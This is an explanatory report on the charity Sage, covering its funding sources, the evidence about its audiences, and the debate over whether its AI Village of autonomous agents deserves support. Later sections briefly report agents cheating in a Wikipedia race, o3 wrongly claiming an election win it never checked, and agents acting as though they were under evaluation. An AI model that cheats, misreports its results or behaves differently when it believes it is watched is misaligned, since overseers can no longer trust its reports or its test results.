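# Sage, maker of AI Digest and the AI Village: its funding, audience and reception

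## What Sage is and who has paid for it

Sage, legally named Sage Future, Inc., is a small US charity that makes free forecasting tools and public demonstrations of what AI can do. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Aaron Ho, a software engineer, founded it in 2022, with Misha Yagudin advising part-time. Lifland stopped working there full-time in July 2022 and Ho left for another job that October, but both stayed on the board with Yagudin. Adam Binksmith, also known as Adam Binks, gave up a PhD in human-computer interaction to join Sage and has run it since 2023.

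Sage's early products were all about forecasting. Quantified Intuitions is a website of exercises for practising probability estimates. In one exercise, Pastcasting, players forecast past events whose outcomes they do not know. Fatebook is a free tool for recording predictions as probabilities and scoring them once the outcome is clear. In October 2023 Sage started AI Digest, a website of interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI. By June 2025 the site had ten explainers and demonstrations and a staff of three, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, an appeal to donors on the funding website Manifund.

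In April 2025, Sage opened the AI Village, its most ambitious project. In this public experiment, AI agents (AI models that take actions such as clicking, typing and sending email over many steps) pursue open-ended goals together. Kozobarich explains how it works in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Each agent has its own virtual computer and shares a group chat with the others. A session opens with a prompt containing the agent's identity, tools and current goal, recent chat messages and a memory file. The agent then takes one action at a time. After 40 actions, it has to add whatever seems worth keeping to the memory file, and it condenses the file when it grows too long. The next session starts from the updated file.

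Each goal lasts one to three weeks. The agents have set up merchandise shops and raised money for Doctors Without Borders, and every few weeks each agent may pick its own goal. The village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Kozobarich reports that by mid-2026 it had 27 running for eight hours a day. The computing bill now covers 216 agent-hours a day, up from eight at the start.

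### The FTX grant and the forecasting pilot

Sage's first funding came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The grant was reportedly for $700,000 and made in May 2022. It was for a pilot of a forecasting platform and a team of paid forecasters who would answer questions relevant to important research.

The founders built a working test version of the platform, but the forecasting itself disappointed them. They gave two reasons later that year. A forecast can earn a score only if people will later agree on the answer, and the disagreements that mattered most in AI governance were hard to turn into questions of that kind. Talented forecasters also had little time to spare. Lifland had meanwhile come to see AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, as extremely important, and crowd forecasting as an unpromising way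 to attack it. He stepped back to a part-time advisory role. Sage changed course, and Ho wrote most of the software for the first two apps on Quantified Intuitions, which aimed to get people in effective altruism comfortable with putting numbers on their beliefs. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it is a main source of money for AI safety work.)

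Sage lost its only large funder when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, but it does not seem to have lost the grant. Siviq, a website that republishes the annual returns US charities file (Form 990), gives Sage's figures for 2023 and the change from the year before. Subtracting the change gives 2022 revenue of $721,637, enough to cover the whole reported grant. At the end of December 2022, some weeks after the bankruptcy, Sage still held $493,694.

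Sage then drew on that balance. It received no contributions in 2023, and its total income was $3,975, mostly from interest and other investments. It spent $230,053 and finished the year with $267,616. About $77,000 of the spending went on AI Digest, $63,000 on the forecasting tools and the rest on management. Binksmith received $87,895 and Yagudin $35,993, while Lifland and Ho each received less than $9,000. Sage very probably paid for the launch of AI Digest with FTX money, since it had almost nothing else to spend.

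It is less clear whether Sage later had to return any of the FTX money. A bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover payments the company made before it failed, and charities with FTX grants faced that risk for some time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the ftx bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, eventually told grantees that they should be safe from such suits but urged them to check with their own lawyers. Sage's returns list no repayment to FTX. The 2024 return lists $215,866 in legal fees, nearly a third of that year's spending, without stating what they were for. They could be connected to FTX, but that would be a guess.

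### Open Philanthropy and the 2024 accounts

At the start of 2024, Sage had enough money to last about fourteen months at its 2023 rate of spending. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker aligned with effective altruism, gave it two grants of $550,000 each. One was for AI Digest, which Open Philanthropy placed under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The other, placed under forecasting, was for building and maintaining tools like Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions. Open Philanthropy also gave Sage a $7,275 contract for forecasting questions.

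The only other named funder that year was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations and gets its money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. SFF gave Sage a $10,000 "speculation grant", a small award made before its main round, and nothing in the main round.

Sage's support in 2024 was $1,234,225, according to a schedule in its tax return. This is a better figure to use than the $1,506,449 in revenue shown in the copy of the return on Siviq, which almost certainly counts the $267,616 Sage had in the bank at the end of 2023 as new income. The return shows an opening balance of zero, and removing the $267,616 brings revenue down to $1,238,833. Subtracting the year's spending of $698,647 then leaves a surplus of $540,186, which is exactly how much Sage's cash grew between the two year-ends.

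Open Philanthropy's $1.1 million is about 89% of the total, or 99% of the grants whose source is public. The second figure leaves out roughly $124,000 in other support, most of it presumably from donors whose names are withheld from the public copy of the return. By either measure, Sage still depended on one funder, though a different one than before.

Sage spent $302,513 on salaries and related costs in 2024, less than half of its total spending. Besides the legal fees, it paid out $98,000 in grants to recipients not identified in the published figures. It closed the year with $807,802, enough to last just under fourteen months at the 2024 rate of spending. This fits what AI Digest told donors in June 2025, which was that, as of the end of May, Sage had enough money to last until about February 2026. That was about nine months' worth, short of the year's worth it wanted to keep in hand at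 all times.

### The 2025 appeal

Sage asked for money to run AI Digest for twelve months from May 2025, and it offered donors three budgets.

The smallest budget, "Continuation", was $0.8 million. It would have kept the existing team, equivalent to 2.75 full-time staff, and paid for a new explainer or demonstration every one and a half to two months. "Growth", at $1.5 million, would have added two researchers or engineers and raised the pace to one or two major releases a month. "Ambitious growth", at $2.3 million, would have brought the team to 6.75 by about the end of the year, including a second person for outreach and marketing. The aim was to have people ready to explain events during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Sage said hiring at that rate would be difficult, as it had struggled to hire in 2024. It strongly preferred the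 "Growth" budget, it said.

Staffing accounted for most of the difference between the three budgets. The allowance for running AI models rose only from $50,000 a year in the smallest budget to $90,000 in the largest, and marketing from $10,000 to $100,000. Running the AI Village around the clock would add about $500,000 a year to whichever budget donors chose, though Sage noted that free research credits from the companies that make the models could cover this.

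Several donors responded, most of them in public comments beneath the appeal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $100,000 directly to Sage. Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, gave $71,700 in stages from a budget Manifund gave him to grant at his own discretion. He asked Sage to spend it on the AI Village but did not make that a legal condition. Erik Jenner gave $25,000 and Thomas Larsen $10,000. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda gave what he called a token grant, and Austin Chen, who approved the appeal for Manifund, gave a small amount. The appeal also lists an expected $100,000 grant for the village from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, but in a comment elsewhere Sage counted that money as already received.

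### Why one SFF panel paid for everything

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a larger sum for Sage in 2025 than it had before. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $170,000 for Sage as general support. SFF recommended the full amount through its Freedom Track and nothing through its Main Track or Fairness Track.

A track is a panel of grant evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. In 2025 the Main Track had six, and the two specialised tracks, for applications related to freedom or fairness, had three each. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each charity. Tallinn makes a similar estimate of how much to defer to each recommender. Software turns these estimates into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust.

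Sage applied under a different heading, but the Main and Fairness panels could still have directed money to it, because any applicant with a speculation grant qualified for evaluation by all three tracks and Sage had one. None of Sage's money came from the nine recommenders on those two panels, out of twelve in total, or from the "synthetic mean", a simulated recommender that averages the views of all twelve.

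That is thin support, but it counts against Sage less than it might seem to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed the process to favour charities that at least one recommender is excited about over charities that everyone mildly likes, and many others on the 2025 list got their whole award from one track. However, the Freedom Track's recommenders, who included Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, were generous. They proposed $13.99 million in all, when SFF had expected between $2 million and $4 million. Sage's portion was a little over 1% of the total they proposed.

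A second list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), was published to guide other donors. It shows which charities would have received more in simulations that gave the recommenders another $5 million and another $15 million. Sage is not on the list, though the simulations may still have given it a small increase, because the list omits increases that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of what the charity had asked for.

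Sage had also received a $20,000 speculation grant earlier in 2025. According to a footnote to the announcement, SFF deducts a speculation grant from the final recommendation when the grant is the smaller of the two. The total was therefore $170,000, made up of the earlier $20,000 and $150,000 in new money.

### What the known money adds up to

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
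| FTX Future Fund | May 2022 | $700,000 (as reported) | Pilot forecasting platform and paid forecasters |
| Open Philanthropy, AI risk programme | May 2024 | $550,000 | AI Digest |
| Open Philanthropy, forecasting programme | May 2024 | $550,000 | Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions |
| Open Philanthropy | Date not known | $7,275 | Contract for forecasting questions |
| SFF | 2024 | $10,000 | Speculation grant |
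| SFF | 2025 | $170,000 (recommended; includes a $20,000 speculation grant) | General support |
| Foresight Institute | 2025 | $100,000 (expected) | AI Village |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2025 | $100,000 | AI Village |
| Joel Becker, from a Manifund budget | 2025 | $71,700 | AI Village, by preference |
| Erik Jenner | 2025 | $25,000 | AI Digest appeal |
| Thomas Larsen | 2025 | $10,000 | AI Digest appeal |

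The five gifts from Foresight and the individual donors total $306,700, which is $493,300 short of the smallest budget. Adding all of SFF's $170,000 reduces the shortfall to $323,300.

Sage did not plan to close that gap with small gifts. Its contact at Open Philanthropy had tentatively indicated a willingness to fund AI Digest at the Continuation level or $100,000 to $200,000 below it, which means between $600,000 and $800,000. If that money arrived, the known total for the year would be between about $1.08 million and $1.28 million, enough for Sage to carry on comfortably but at least $220,000 short of the budget it wanted.

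The largest gap in the record is whether the money arrived. By early December 2026, no renewal had come to light from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), under either name. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations that autumn, but no result for Sage is known. Tax returns do not help yet, because Sage signed its 2024 return in November 2025 and, on the same timetable, would have filed its 2025 return only in November 2026.

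The village was still running in mid-2026, months after Sage had expected to run out of money, and on a far larger scale, which is indirect evidence that someone paid for it. When Sage estimated that running nonstop would cost $500,000 a year, the village had four agents, which would make 96 agent-hours a day. By mid-2026 it was running for more than twice that. This comparison can't establish a budget, because model prices change and some agents cost much more than others. Still, a $50,000 allowance for computing seems too small for 27 agents. A renewed grant or free credits from AI companies could explain how the village kept running.

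### The donors' ties to Sage

Many of the people who gave in 2025 already knew the recipients. The appeal lists Kokotajlo as Sage's adviser on the AI Village, and he and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Becker disclosed a personal friendship with Lifland and Yagudin but described the conflict of interest as not serious. Larsen declared no conflict, despite having also co-written *AI 2027*. Jenner mentioned no connection. Kokotajlo and Becker account for $171,700, or 83%, of the $206,700 that came through these four.

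The institutions also overlap, though more loosely. Foresight was due to receive $175,000 of Tallinn's money in the same SFF round that supported Sage. AI safety is a small field, and a donor who knows the founders may be unusually well placed to judge their work. But gifts from a project's own adviser and its founders' friends are weak evidence of what a stranger would pay for it. The two Open Philanthropy grants are better evidence, but they date from almost a year before the AI Village existed.

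## The audiences Sage seeks and the evidence that it reaches them

Sage seeks two audiences. Its forecasting tools are for people who want to put numbers on their beliefs, most of them in or near effective altruism. AI Digest is for policy professionals and the educated public. Forecasters discuss Sage's tools openly on forums, but officials rarely say publicly what they read, so nearly everything known about AI Digest's reach in government comes from Sage.

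### Forecasters and the EA community

In 2022, Sage argued that Quantified Intuitions was needed because many people in EA preferred words like "likely" and "plausible" to probabilities, though readers interpret such words differently. Sage expected this to get worse as the movement grew and drew in people with mixed views on the value of subjective probabilities. It had only anecdotes to support this. Sage proposed practice with quick feedback as a remedy. One early player of the site's calibration game reported playing it for a few hours.

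In February 2023 Sage added *The Estimation Game*, a monthly set of questions that require rough calculation. Community groups could run it as a ready-made event, and Sage planned custom versions for EA conferences. Players liked it, though one objected to needing a Google account and another pointed out that a question about Californian zip codes favoured Americans.

Fatebook has received the warmest response. When a prediction falls due, the site emails the user a prompt to resolve it as yes, no or ambiguous. It then computes a Brier score from the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Predictions are private unless the user shares them.

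Fatebook began as an add-on for the workplace chat program Slack. Teams at the careers charity 80,000 Hours and at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, were among the first testers, and a user at the charity Founders Pledge soon reported using it there. The web version followed in July 2023. Binksmith's *Fatebook* (2023) announced it on the EA Forum, where a commenter asked for a quicker way to enter questions. Binksmith suggested a browser extension that would work inside Google Docs, where EA organisations write their reports and strategies. Sage released the extension in February 2024.

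The announcement of Fatebook's extension got 27 points and no comments on the EA Forum, compared with 143 points and 15 comments for the web version, according to Binksmith's profile there. Forum points are a poor guide to usefulness, though. In a comment on *Introducing Fatebook*, the launch post on LessWrong, a user named Raemon described the extension as one of the most crucial parts of the product. Raemon called Fatebook "a game changer" for incorporating predictions into decisions and gave Sage $1,000, but criticised the Slack version because its bulky messages make it awkward to post several predictions in one conversation. Another LessWrong reviewer described using Fatebook as habitually as Google Search, and called the launch post a well-written advertisement.

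Sage's tools have some uptake beyond these forums. Beeminder, a goal-tracking service, built an integration that prods its users to keep making forecasts. It also published one staff member's record from Fatebook, which is meant to reveal errors in its users' confidence. He was markedly overconfident, as events he had rated 90% likely happened only about 55% of the time.

None of this shows how many people use Fatebook. Sage tracks both the number of forecasts made each day and the number of people making them, so it can distinguish a few heavy users from many light ones, but its launch posts gave no totals. Binksmith later told Raemon that other projects had left him little time for Fatebook.

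The 2024 appeal for the forecasting tools raised little, but that may not reflect on the tools themselves, because several other forecasting projects in the same community funding round also raised little. Manifund's *Forecasting* page shows $1,020 raised, to the nearest ten dollars, for Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions together. Raemon's $1,000 could be nearly all of it, though Raemon did not say in the comment where the money went. The other projects included a site that checks the accuracy of prediction markets ($3,860), a play-money market ($2,400) and a series of meetups ($657).

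Donors also had a good reason to hold back, because Sage disclosed in its Manifund appeal that it had already received $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy. A free tool can have many users who never think of paying for it, especially when a large funder just has. The amount raised is therefore weak evidence about use, though it does show that Sage failed to diversify its funding, which was one aim of the appeal. Sage had also named outcomes that would count as failure for the project, including a user base that did not grow and no growth in use among "high-impact teams". Those would be much better tests, but outsiders don't have the figures to apply them.

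### The yearly forecasting survey

A firmer count comes from a survey AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, amid arguments over whether AI progress was stalling. Respondents forecast where several measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) reported 421 respondents in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, after filtering the data. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, so later respondents had better information.

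The research institute Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with what happened. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how often these ranges contained it, which would be close to 80% of the time if they were well judged.

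| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
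| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, and badly on revenue. Some of the accuracy was luck, because on FrontierMath the median forecast before o3 was about 30% too low and the median afterwards about 10% too high, and the two errors largely cancelled. Some of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August rather than December 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, the top of the range of growth many respondents had in mind, would have given only $19.2 billion.

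The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecaster put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

The scoring was not fully independent of Sage. Lifland, who sits on its board, was in charge of deciding the outcomes and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Five of the eleven questions depended on benchmark scores, which left limited room for judgement. The question about public concern left more room, because its answer depended on which months were averaged.

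Several hundred people completed the survey's demanding questionnaire, which is evidence of Sage's reach. They came mainly through AI Digest's account on X (formerly Twitter) and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. Two of Sage's 2025 donors, Larsen and Kokotajlo, also took part, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* places them 16th and 41st of the 413 people on the leaderboard. At least in this case, Sage's channels mostly reached people who already took AI risk seriously.

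That post also announced a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. The number of respondents is not known. At least one forecaster used Sage's figure for the AI companies' revenue as a starting point for 2026 predictions published on the EA Forum.

### How the explainers are meant to change decisions

AI Digest's premise is that policymakers and the public need to be well informed about AI, and that it can give them direct experience of what the models do, which papers and reports can't. Its staff first forecast which capabilities will matter most over the coming months and years. They study those capabilities with outside researchers and through their own experiments, then build a short explainer or demonstration that readers can try. They want readers to get better at predicting what AI will do next.

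In its 2025 appeal, AI Digest described how it expected its explainers to affect the world. It mainly expected them to give journalists, experts and members of the educated public interested in AI better-grounded views. These readers' opinions and advocacy would then influence governments, above all the US government. It also expected some officials to find the explainers on their own, and policy experts had advised Sage that Twitter was one of the best ways to reach officials in large numbers. Sage thought that people who work at AI companies, or move in the same circles, might also change how those companies behave without government intervention, though it was less excited about this possibility.

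Sage cares most about government decisions but does not write mainly for government. It said this was partly because its team had no particular expertise in policy. It had also received advice that a broader audience would give it more influence on policy in the long run. It still gave policymakers extra weight when choosing what to do, and it expected to change this approach if it hired someone with policy experience, ideally based in Washington.

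Binksmith is firm that the village "isn't an advocacy project". He says it is meant to help people build their own understanding of AI rather than to make the most persuasive case for AI safety. He supports advocacy by others but thinks it risks distorting the truth, so some groups should concentrate on explaining. Sage still chooses its subjects by what it thinks people most need to know for AI to go well, such as the rate of progress or models that fake good behaviour. Readers who worry about other effects of AI might choose differently, but Sage's choice of subjects still leaves people free to reach their own conclusions. An official who watched the agents fumble a simple task and came away less alarmed would presumably count as a success, as long as the impression was accurate.

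The main way Sage's work can do good takes several steps, and Sage controls only the quality of what the reader sees. The reader has to learn something true, change their mind because of it and pass the new view on. That view then has to reach someone in power who acts differently and for the better.

### What Sage could show by June 2025

The best evidence that Sage reaches its audiences is that people use its material in their own work. Sage reported that the UK civil service used two of its pieces, a demonstration of AI agents and the explainer *How fast is AI improving?*, in training on frontier AI. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, showed congressional staff a video of the AI Village during a panel on agents. Several courses also used Sage's work, including two run by the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, a technical governance course from Arcadia Impact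 and the Kira bootcamps for EU policymakers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, put a screenshot of *How fast is AI improving?* in his slides for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

All of this is plausible, but confirmation from the users is hard to find. The British government's *Artificial intelligence skills for all* lists civil service courses by title and level, but not the materials used in them. The Center for AI Policy held briefings for congressional staff, including one on AI and cybersecurity in March 2025, but that was before the village opened. The public outline of BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* lists the units but not the readings. It advertised 20 places at the time. A course of that size reaches few people directly, though it could matter a good deal if its graduates go on to work in government.

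Endorsements are easier to check, and they come largely from the same small field. Sage listed endorsements from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Sage's main funder, Open Philanthropy, and Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, Sage's partner on the survey. In *Join Chris to support Sage Future*, Painter ranked Sage's projects among the best and most useful he had found for forecasting and explaining AI.

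AI Digest had about 15,000 newsletter subscribers in June 2025. Its Twitter posts had received 1.6 million impressions over the previous twelve months, most of them after it opened the village and published an explainer on research by METR, a group that tests AI models. Its Twitter following had grown from about 800 to 3,800 in roughly two and a half months. Posts on Reddit had received about a million views.

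These numbers measure different things, and none of them measures influence. An impression means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. People who viewed a Reddit post may never have visited AI Digest, since Sage designed some of those posts to be read on their own. Subscribers have at least chosen to receive the newsletter, though Sage had begun small experiments with Google ads to find more. *How fast is AI improving?* reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, but later articles failed to attract attention there.

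Sage also reported that a senior White House adviser on AI followed it on Twitter, and guessed that the adviser was one of the most powerful people working on AI in the Trump administration. The follow does not show that the adviser read an explainer or that one changed the adviser's mind. The civil service training is better evidence, because someone had to look at Sage's work and decide that officials should see it. But no public example shows that the training led an official to make a different decision. The closest evidence in Sage's record comes from its forecasting work, where Raemon reported that Fatebook had become part of making decisions.

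All these audience figures date from June 2025 or earlier, and no newer count was found. The village has grown greatly since then, with more agents running for longer hours, but that does not mean that more people are watching.

### Counting anecdotes

Sage publishes its work free online and cannot easily see who uses it, so it decided to collect anecdotes of use, endorsement and collaboration, and to weight each by its importance. It gives the hypothetical example of a White House aide who uses one of AI Digest's figures in conversation with a top official, who then acts differently on an important decision. Sage would probably never hear about it. It therefore planned to seek out anecdotes, track general reach and endorsements as supporting evidence, and avoid chasing page views. It said it was uncertain about the method and asked for feedback.

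There are good reasons for this. If a few readers have far more power than everyone else, a measure that counts all readers equally will be misleading. A team judged on views would spend more time on Reddit, where Sage expects very influential readers to be much rarer than on Twitter.

The method can't distinguish hidden influence from no influence. If one of Sage's explainers had quietly shaped an important decision, outsiders would see some training courses and a few well-placed followers, but no trace of the decision. They would see much the same if it had shaped nothing. Because the evidence is about equally probable either way, it should change beliefs about Sage's influence very little. The anecdotes suggest that some people in government look at Sage's work, but they do little to establish whether looking at it makes a difference.

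The list will also tend to grow as Sage searches harder, even if Sage's influence stays flat, and Sage decides how much each item counts. It could guard against this with its own forecasting methods, by predicting how many uses of each kind it will learn of in a year and publishing the result. Asking a fixed group of policy staff which sources they had used would be better still, since that would also include people who had never heard of AI Digest.

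Sage keeps some of its anecdotes private but offers the full list to potential donors, so its 2025 funders may have had better evidence than the public has.

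## The dispute among AI safety donors and researchers over the AI Village

AI safety donors and researchers disagree about whether the AI Village deserves far more money or distracts from better work. Much of the argument took place in the comments on Kokotajlo's LessWrong post *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025). Kokotajlo had suggested the idea for the village to Sage in August 2024, and he warned readers that this made him a bit biased.

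### Kokotajlo's case for $4 million a year

Kokotajlo made a "wild" guess that the AI safety field should spend about $4 million a year on the village, or about 4% of the roughly $100 million he assumed the field spends annually. He later explained that he didn't want donors to give the village that much before funding anything else. He might give elsewhere himself once the village had about $400,000 a year for computing, his estimate of the cost of running four agents nonstop.

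He called the village a qualitative benchmark, meaning it shows what agents can do and tend to do without reducing it to a score. He compared it to a row of pictures made from the same prompt by successive versions of the image generator Midjourney. Anyone can see the progress in the pictures, while a chart of the company's revenue would show it poorly.

Agents in the village get a broad goal and have to work out what to attempt, whereas ordinary benchmarks give them a clear, manageable task. In mid-2025 they mostly failed at this step, because they planned without realising the limits of their abilities. They can also ask people for help, which few benchmarks allow. Kokotajlo's example was an event the agents organised in San Francisco to celebrate a piece of interactive fiction they had written. They kept forgetting things and didn't secure a venue in time, so they held it in Dolores Park,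 but 23 people came. By then the village had run for 64 days at two hours a day, or less than six days of nonstop running.

He thought the village, given more time, might reveal things nobody had considered testing for. For example, some companies' models might be more inclined to seek power than others, or teams of agents might correct each other's mistakes and so complete longer tasks than tests of single agents suggest. He also expected the village to go viral repeatedly and teach the public that AI can act by itself.

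### A target for AI companies

AI companies are good at improving whatever they can measure. One critic of Kokotajlo's post said that ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers competed to classify, set off the past decade's progress in AI. A good public test of open-ended agents could do the same for agents, using money from donors who wanted to make AI safer. Another commenter considered capability evaluations harmful unless the evaluators work to stop companies from training against them, and feared that a successful village would inspire imitators who cared less about safety.

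Kokotajlo agreed that this was the main way the village could do harm. He replied that the same argument would count against METR and a similar testing group, Apollo Research, and that anyone who approves of them should probably approve of the village. He also asked whether he should suppress information about what AI can do. He said he was taking "a leap of faith" that the benefits of public understanding would outweigh the harm of helping companies.

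The critics rejected the comparison. The first argued that if METR's tests also speed up AI development, that is a reason to worry about METR. The second distinguished sharing what people already know from building a new way to find out, and argued that the important question is whether companies can run the test repeatedly to check whether a change to their model has helped. Someone, apparently Kokotajlo, then conceded that his question about suppression was a fair test only for information the companies do not already have.

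The critics have the stronger argument in principle, but it applies only weakly to the village as it was. The second critic was unsure how easily the existing village could be repeated, and worried more about larger versions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, observe that any task defined precisely enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train for. The village's goals and agents change and it has no overall score, so a company would learn little from it about whether recent training worked. If Sage standardised and repeated the village, it would be more useful to companies and also better science.

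### Better uses of the money

One commenter thought $4 million was a lot to spend on what was essentially a good capabilities benchmark, and would rather have funded LessWrong or ten people building tests of alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he also gave to LessWrong and alignment research. He thought the suggested tests avoided the hard part of the problem, because an advanced model might know all the rules and pass every test, and researchers still couldn't tell whether it was well-meaning or faking.

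That criticism of the tests is fair, but it also applies to the village. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), Sage's own review of the year, reports that by late 2025 the agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as a day "in this simulation".

An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argued more fully against Kokotajlo's proposal. The adviser saw the village as one exploration among many and thought AI already had enough hype. Kokotajlo's post came with a fictional story in which more than 100 village agents campaign for a pause in AI development in late 2027. If that was the best case, the adviser wrote, donors should pay for campaigning directly. The adviser also suggested asking campaigners how much a fun demonstration of agents would help them and what they would pay for it. The adviser's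 broader complaint was that the field was losing focus by funding one indirect project after another.

Kokotajlo replied that the campaigning agents were just a funny thing that might happen, not the main source of the village's value. He expected to learn about as much from the village over the next few years as from METR, which in his view builds the most important benchmarks of progress towards human-level AI. He admitted he might have been distracted from more obvious things to fund.

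Returning to the METR comparison, the adviser later argued that evaluators face a dilemma, because they create false confidence if they fail to bring out a model's full abilities and do the companies' development work for them in public if they succeed. Another commenter doubted that evaluators make so much difference, citing one software benchmark on which Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with only a basic command-line tool and 74% with a better set-up. The commenter added that METR's efforts to get more out of models were tiny compared with OpenAI's own training, but had no strong view on whether the same held for the village.

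Nobody seems to have asked campaigners the adviser's question. The Center for AI Policy showed congressional staff a video of the village, but a group needs much less reason to show a free video than to pay for one.

### Clumsy and endearing agents

The Midjourney comparison works only for people who see the whole row of pictures. Someone shown just the first would conclude that computers draw badly. A commenter who found Kokotajlo's post persuasive still worried that most people see only a snapshot of the village, and that an agent losing track of its own Google documents might convince them that agents are rubbish or even a dead end. Once agents become good, AI companies will be eager to show them off, and the public will no longer need the village to see what agents can do.

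Kokotajlo accepted that the village would have to change. He thought Sage would be doing it wrong if the agents were only doing what a company might do in a product demonstration. He wanted to see them do philosophy, make difficult ethical and political decisions and examine their own values.

Other readers worried about the agents' charm. One who had followed the village for months had come to think less of it because the agents were "just too lovable". This reader thought the agents' endearing failures made viewers root for them and conclude that AI was mostly harmless. Kokotajlo had predicted this reaction in his post and admitted to sharing it. He replied that he had never meant the village mainly as a scary demonstration, and that if it made people expect slower progress, perhaps they were right to.

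That defence depends on the village giving an accurate impression, and in the same reply Kokotajlo said he was "quite worried" that it did not. It could mislead viewers because the software around the models might be poor, the companies had not trained the models to use it, and the agents kept getting in one another's way.

Sage's choice of goals can influence the impression the Village gives. A supporter asked for less cute goals that might bring out cheating and other dark tendencies. Sage replied that it had reported some, including cheating in a race through Wikipedia and o3's false belief that it had won a leadership election whose result it had not checked. But the agents were mostly cooperative and clumsy, so Sage mostly reported that. "Make as much money as possible" had been a leading candidate for the first goal, but the agents had no bank accounts and would probably have leaked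 the details of any they were given, since Gemini had just posted its own Twitter password and got banned. Sage chose charity fundraising instead.

The only evidence of how newcomers react comes from Sage's staff. According to a footnote in Kokotajlo's post, Tekofsky found that people with no interest in AI mostly said the village finally made it feel real. A survey of viewers before and after watching would do more to settle this dispute than further argument, but none has been found.

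### Help from sympathetic people

The San Francisco event is less impressive if the guests and helpers were already fans of the project. The agents had asked to hold it at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue popular with AI safety researchers. A commenter on *My pitch for the AI Village*, speaking for the venue, said it had declined largely because an event there would have felt more fake than one at a mainstream venue. It also wasn't a good deal for Lighthaven. The commenter wanted to know whether agents could win over strangers with a cold email, and thought that helpers from the AI safety community undermined the point of the village.

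Sage mostly agreed. It was already testing the village with the public chat closed, so that visitors could no longer suggest ideas or help carry them out. It added that an agent would show some strategic sense if it worked out for itself that it should ask sympathetic people, and that this would be worth seeing.

Tekofsky reports that, with people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and held the event. Sage closed the chat partway through the next goal, a competition to sell merchandise, in which the agents made about $200. They later recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed without a control condition, and gained 98 subscribers for a newsletter in a week. Tekofsky calls these later results almost fully autonomous but notes that the village's viewers often served as audience and customers. After the chat closed, viewers could no longer prompt the agents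 there, but they still gave them a friendly audience.

The figures can't show how much the prompting mattered either, because the goals, the models and the running hours all changed too. Sage repeated the charity goal in 2026, and the newer agents raised less money, as AI Digest reported in *More capable AI, less money raised*. They put some of their effort into social media for AI agents, where they talked to themselves in circles. This comparison is also loose, because Claude Opus took part only in the second year.

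### Science or communication

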